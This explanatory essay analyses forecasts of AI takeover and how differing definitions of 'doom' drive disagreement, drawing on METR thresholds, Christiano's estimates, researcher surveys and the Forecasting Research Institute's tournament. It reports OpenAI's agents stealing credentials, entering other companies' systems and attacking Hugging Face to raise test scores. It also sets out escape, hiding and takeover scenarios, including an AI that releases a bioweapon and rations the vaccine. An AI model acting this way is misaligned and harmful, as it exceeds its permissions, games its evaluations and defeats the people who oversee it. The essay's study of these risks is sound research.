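If the whole story ran at 75% speed from April 2025, the last month of human control would fall in late 2028 and the killing in early 2032. But there is no good reason to expect every part to slow equally. Chip factories and robots have their own delays, and a forecast of when AI can code is little help in predicting when a general will trust it with missiles.

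### Is escape always easiest and extermination hardest?

The order in which the conditions occur in AI 2027 might suggest ranking them by the capability they require. Part of that ranking follows logically. If everyone is dead and the AI is still running, nobody can correct it or take power back from it. Any AI that can bring this about can therefore also meet the conditions for escape and irreversible control, so extermination requires at least as much capability as either.

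This reasoning fails if the AI does not need to survive. Perry World House also gives a reason to treat killing and conquest separately. Fearon thinks AGI could give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction while leaving the great powers as vulnerable to one another's missiles as they are now. Mass killing would then become easier, but conquest would remain hard.

An AI can also achieve a harder kind of defeat before an easier one. Greenblatt noted that weaker AIs might kill more people than stronger ones. On AXRP, Lifland recalled a scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon before it can survive without human help, then gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to supply the labour its robots can't. The AI would take control by first killing billions of people. It would need expert biology, a hidden stock of vaccine and a willingness to take a large risk, but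 not superintelligence. Its plan would still depend on the survivors staying frightened and nobody else copying the vaccine.

Control through institutions changes the order at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose companies and governments can retrain or replace any one of their AI systems, but could no longer function if they removed them all. People could then lose control for good even though no single system has escaped correction, hacked anything, or hidden from anyone. The AIs would only need to be competent and wouldn't need robots, but they would need years of willing cooperation from people.

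An AI may also find it harder to stay hidden than to escape. To hide forever, it would have to keep evading defenders whose tools improve every year. Lifland expects that if other companies had trustworthy AIs, they could use them to watch for rogue ones. By contrast, an AI that seized an automated army in an afternoon would need to deceive people only until then, and it would meet the conditions for escape and conquest at the same time.

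Lifland thinks an early escape makes the most sense for an AI that cannot make its successors share its goals. Such an AI will lose its influence when the company replaces it, so it might try to escape even if it would probably fail. The first AIs to try to escape for good may therefore be fairly weak, and people may catch them. That would be encouraging, but people would learn little from it about more capable AIs that had better reasons to stay.

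### Warning thresholds and current models

Published warning thresholds cover the beginning of this process far better than the end. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. In January 2026 the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench.com, which charts AI's progress towards takeover. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) conceded that nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for a takeover. Nobody had run RepliBench, a test of whether models can copy themselves, on the newest models for almost a year.

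The website scored the time horizon against eight hours. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that METR did not think eight hours was enough for takeover and called 40 hours its working lower bound. He soon softened this to "an initial guess at a warning threshold" for rogue replication and for AI that speeds up its developers' work tenfold. He did not know exactly how METR had chosen the number, but said that people can't start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. He added that an AI would have to exploit its own advantages and get much better at dealing with opponents and other agents to do so. The website then switched to 40 hours.

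The figure is a guess about escape and research, not a threshold for conquest, extermination or control through institutions. A week-long task is an especially poor guide to the danger of control through institutions, because many AIs doing short, dull jobs could make people just as dependent on them.

METR also struggles to measure horizons that long. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but the upper end of its error range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the agents they use internally. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarises the report, gives those agents a time horizon of at least two days, about as far as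 the tasks could measure. It adds that they could plausibly start minimal rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. On the scales above, they could begin an escape but probably not sustain it.

If two days means 16 working hours, and the horizon doubles every four months as Kokotajlo estimated in April, models would have reached 40 hours in just over five months, around the end of August 2026. There were too few long tasks to confirm that. Kwa had expected poor cooperation to be one of the weaknesses holding AIs back, but in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated.

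Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, so the case for low risk now has to rely more on its safeguards.

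## How much of the disagreement comes from different definitions?

Anthropic's claim of low risk covered only its own models at one date. Estimates for AI in general are harder to compare, because a careful person can give different answers to different versions of the question. Paul Christiano, who had seen people misinterpret numbers he gave on a podcast, answered several versions together in 2023.

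He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them:

15% (AI that people build takes over) + 7% (that AI doesn't take over, but builds smarter AI that later does) = 22%

He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete:

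11% (because of a takeover) + 9% (for other reasons, such as a more destructive war) = 20%

And he gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years:

22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die without a takeover) + 15% (other failures, such as a permanent dystopia) = 46%

Christiano could accurately have given his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition of doom. The highest figure is about four times the lowest, although all four reflect the same beliefs.

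The figures also imply about a 50% chance (11 ÷ 22) that most people die if AI takes over. The true ratio may be a little higher, because the 11% excludes deaths more than ten years after powerful AI arrives. By "most" he meant more than half, and he said the figure was close to the share of people he expected to die. Greenblatt later reached a similar expected death toll for a takeover. Neither the 11% nor the 20% is a probability of extinction, which would have to be lower.

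Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Some of his estimates for different definitions differ by less than that day-to-day variation.

The gap between two people's estimates can also depend on the definition. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Christiano's p(doom) is almost four times as high, but his probability that most people die is at most about twice Buterin's probability of extinction. The deadlines differ too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Buterin expects most kinds of doom to be fatal and Christiano does not.

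In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems rule politically but leave people much freedom in their private lives. They count the first three as existential risks but not the last. By their definition, humanity could therefore survive in a world that Christiano would call an AI takeover. They note that doom is less probable under a stricter definition.

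### What happens when the wording changes

Surveys of AI researchers show how much wording matters, though not always in the way definitions would predict. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. Most received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and nobody received more than one.

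| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control should have drawn lower answers than the one about AI advances in general, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could ruin humanity. A terrorist could also use it to make a pathogen, for example. Yet the median answer to the control question was twice as high. With samples this large, chance would produce a 3.2-point gap between the means less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 edition had the same two medians. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to picture. Whatever the reason, the researchers cannot all have been basing their answers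 on a settled view of the future.

All three versions of the question combine extinction with disempowerment. A median of 5% could mean that researchers expect a small chance that everyone dies or a small chance that people survive without power, and the answers don't show which. The 100-year deadline made little difference to the answers, so researchers either expected most of the risk to fall within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

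Other questions in the survey had larger wording effects. Researchers gave 2047 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116, though the two achievements sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of the odds of unlikely events. These differences did not come from the definition of disaster, and many people may have no stable estimate to report.

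Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she wrote that those results were coming soon.

Different groups also disagree when the wording is similar. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the first question in the table. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the audience chose to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. The organisers had also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development. But none of these differences changed the definition of the disaster. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or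 permanent disempowerment before 2100, also well above the researchers' figure.

### Twenty-two people and one definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested how much disagreement remains when everybody answers the same question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried people in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were subject experts. All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

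The two sides debated for eight weeks online and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics, who also read Karnofsky's series of essays on why this may be the most important century, spent a median of 80 hours, and the worried group spent 31. Both groups and the organisers came up with about 250 candidate "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and change somebody's forecast.

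Everyone used a written definition of existential catastrophe, in which humanity either goes extinct or collapses so badly that for a million years the world's output stays below $1 trillion a year or its population stays below a million. That is close to extermination, so a rich world of eight billion people living under AI rule would not count.

The groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because they thought governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason related to definitions, having moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would fall short of it.

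Changing the question altered the picture far more than the debate had. All the figures below are medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Worried group | Sceptical group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | About 170 to 1 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 to 1 |
| Any of a broad set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | About 5 to 1 |
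| Any of the same bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

The broad set covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. When the outcome broadens and the deadline stays at 2100, the ratio shrinks enormously, but the gap in percentage points gets wider. Both measures agree that the gap closes when the deadline moves to a thousand years. The worried group put nearly all of its risk before 2100. The sceptics thought trouble was likelier later, with 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. (Medians for separate periods do not add up to the median for the whole.)

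Some of this agreement has little to do with AI defeating humanity. The broad set includes people using AI to harm other people, and the sceptics gave a 4% chance that such misuse would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the worried group. The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100. The worried group gave this a 12% chance and the sceptics 0.02%.

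Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides understood each other's arguments well. Both thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Sceptics expected slow adoption, a long tail of jobs that still needed people, and slow progress in robotics. They were five times as likely as the worried group to expect that people would build powerful AI and then not use it widely. They also doubted that an AI could easily kill people in remote places, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to other species.

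#### What would change their minds

The organisers calculated how far settling each crux could be expected to narrow the disagreement. The most useful crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. For a typical pair of people, one from each side, settling that question would be expected to reduce a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

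Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where METR does not find those abilities, which would lower the worried partner's estimate to about 19%. If METR did find them, the worried partner's estimate would rise to about 30% and the sceptic's would hardly change, so the gap would widen. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and entered other companies' systems in July 2026, but they did not keep running beyond the company's reach, so the question is still open.

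Other groups of sceptics may move more. The sceptic in this pair would go from 0.196% to 0.22%, but the median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics as a group simply thought the finding very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants for their disagreement, so the project shows why people at the two extremes differ but gives little information about the many people between them.

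More recent results from the institute show that estimates can differ widely even when the definition stays the same. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid by 2030, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the assumed speed of progress. For a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters gave 70% and experts 62%. Superforecasters are usually less worried than experts about extinction, so they seem to doubt that an AI disaster would be that large, rather than that AI could cause one.

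Superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply about timing in 2023 but may disagree less now. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026, superforecasters expected one major software milestone in 2028 and experts expected it in 2030. These forecasts don't show when either group expects AI to displace humans. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records don't show which group to believe.

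### Holding the victory condition fixed

One way to sort many disputes over AI takeover is to ask both sides how likely AI is to meet a particular victory condition by a particular date. If their estimates converge, the two sides were using one word for different outcomes. If the estimates still differ, they disagree about what will happen. If both sides expect the same future but only one calls it a defeat, they disagree about values, which no forecast can settle.

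One exchange shows why the test is needed. A writer understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million, and suggested four possible reasons: there might be no human-level AI by then, AI at that level might be unable to take over, misalignment might never become so severe, or AI might take over and leave some people alive. Any of these could explain so low an estimate, but different definitions could explain the gap with someone who feared a takeover only in the last case. The writer therefore asked instead for the chance of a violent takeover if human-level AI did arrive by 2032.

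The table applies the test to five disputes from earlier sections.

| Dispute | Condition held fixed | One side | Other side | Does the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Vermeer | Extermination | Doesn't need it for his argument | Very hard, though not impossible | Yes |
| Greenblatt, and Yudkowsky and Soares | Extermination, given a takeover | About 25% | Close to certain | No |
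| Cotra and Lee | AI that could outlive humanity | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years | No |
| Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment | People could correct AI much more easily | About one in four, once AI is capable, in demand and hard to make safe | Partly |
| Kulveit and colleagues, and their critic | Irreversible control, counting AI's owners among the people | Competition could bring it about | Ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment disaster | Partly |

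Karnofsky and Vermeer seem to disagree if one reads only their titles, but both can be right, because AI could defeat people in Karnofsky's sense without killing them. Vermeer's RAND study is about extinction, so citing it against Karnofsky doesn't refute his claim about defeat.

Greenblatt differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over what a misaligned AI would do with people after a takeover. This disagreement is about the AI's motives, so agreeing on a definition does not remove it. Their overall estimates of extinction can also differ because anyone who thinks a takeover is unlikely will also think extinction is unlikely. But even if, to use invented numbers, both sides gave a takeover a 40% chance, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would imply a 10% chance overall, while a 95% chance would imply 38%.

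Cotra and Lee argued about a single defined milestone, so their disagreement doesn't come from different definitions. They could still disagree over whether a takeover requires self-sufficient AI, but they weren't forecasting that.

The argument between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith is mostly about facts, such as how well people could keep a rogue system in check, but partly about definitions. Aschenbrenner thought life might be tolerable under an AI that people had allowed to take over, whereas Carlsmith counted people's inability to reverse the result as the loss. Even if they agreed on exactly what would happen, they might disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe.

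Differing definitions are a larger problem in the debate over gradual disempowerment. If the term means that most people lose their influence, the two sides are fairly close, since the critic also expects power to concentrate. If it means that the owners of AI lose theirs too, the critic thinks the outcome is far less likely, and the disagreement is factual. The two sides also disagree about whether handing decisions to a well-aligned AI would be a loss at all, and changing the definition won't resolve that.

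### Sceptics who doubt every version

Some critics think AI is unlikely to defeat humanity, however defeat is defined. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence. He thinks engineers can give AI systems goals and limits, much as they have designed safe aircraft engines, and have no reason to release a system they know is unsafe.

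LeCun's argument contradicts Karnofsky's essay less directly than it seems to. The essay assumes that AI would attack, so LeCun could accept all its arithmetic and still expect no attack. Agreeing on what counts as defeat will not reveal this disagreement unless both also say whether they assume AI has a motive to attack.

LeCun's argument is weaker against routes to defeat that don't require AI to want to dominate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of test scores, and gradual disempowerment could happen with AI systems that only want to do their jobs. He would need a separate reason to think people will keep noticing and fixing such failures in time.

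Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. It also argues that an AI can become extremely capable without gaining power over the world if people limit what it can reach, monitor it and keep the authority to overrule it. This argument applies to conquest, escape and irreversible control. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, but they see these as harms that people do to one another with AI. They may therefore sound less sceptical to someone who counts any serious loss of ordinary people's influence as a defeat than to someone asking about rogue machines.

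They have also argued that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events from which to calculate them. Recording this view as a probability of zero would be a mistake. A person who refuses to give a number can't be compared with one who gives 0.12%, so the test can't be applied.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project illustrate the reverse mistake. Several said a 1% risk was high, and one thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Their estimates are far from the worried group's, but their opinions about what governments should do may not be.

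### How much can be called verbal?

The project's figures allow a rough calculation for one kind of misunderstanding. Imagine that a sceptic and a worried person are arguing about "doom" by 2100. The sceptic means existential catastrophe and has 0.12% in mind. The worried person means any of the broad set of bad outcomes, and has 35% in mind. Once the sceptic hears the definition and answers the same question, the figure rises to 7.6%:

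gap before: 35 − 0.12 ≈ 34.9 points  
gap after: 35 − 7.6 = 27.4 points

Different definitions accounted for about a fifth of the gap in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gap falls from about 290-fold to 5-fold when the definitions are matched, a reduction of nearly three quarters on a logarithmic scale. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The ratio is more useful for judging how much two people's views of the world differ.

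That mismatch is about the worst the project's questions could produce, and the real participants avoided it because they had the definition in front of them. Different definitions explained almost none of the 20-point gap they were debating.

The calculation also shows that no single correction for definitions would suit everyone, because definitions affect some people's estimates much more than others'. Moving from existential catastrophe to the broad set over a thousand years doubled the worried group's median, from 20% to 40%, but multiplied the sceptics' by 250. Christiano's own answers varied fourfold. Yudkowsky's and Soares's would vary much less, since they think a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

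For most of the dispute, there is no data from which to calculate how much comes from different definitions. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so their survey cannot show how many researchers would have answered differently if asked about each alone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately about extinction, but their broad set has no item for people who live comfortably but have permanently lost control. Neither survey has figures for conquest or for escape from correction. The five disputes in the table come from a small circle of writers who already take the subject seriously, so counting how many are verbal would tell us little about disagreement among researchers, politicians or the public.

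A short survey could fill this gap by asking the same people for the probability of each of the four conditions by the same date, and the chance that most people would still be alive afterwards. The questions would also have to specify whether AI's owners count among the people who lose control, and whether respondents should assume that governments try to prevent the outcome. Christiano put the chance of people building AI that takes over at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, and 15% given the efforts he expected. That difference is larger than the one between his estimates for a takeover and for most people dying.
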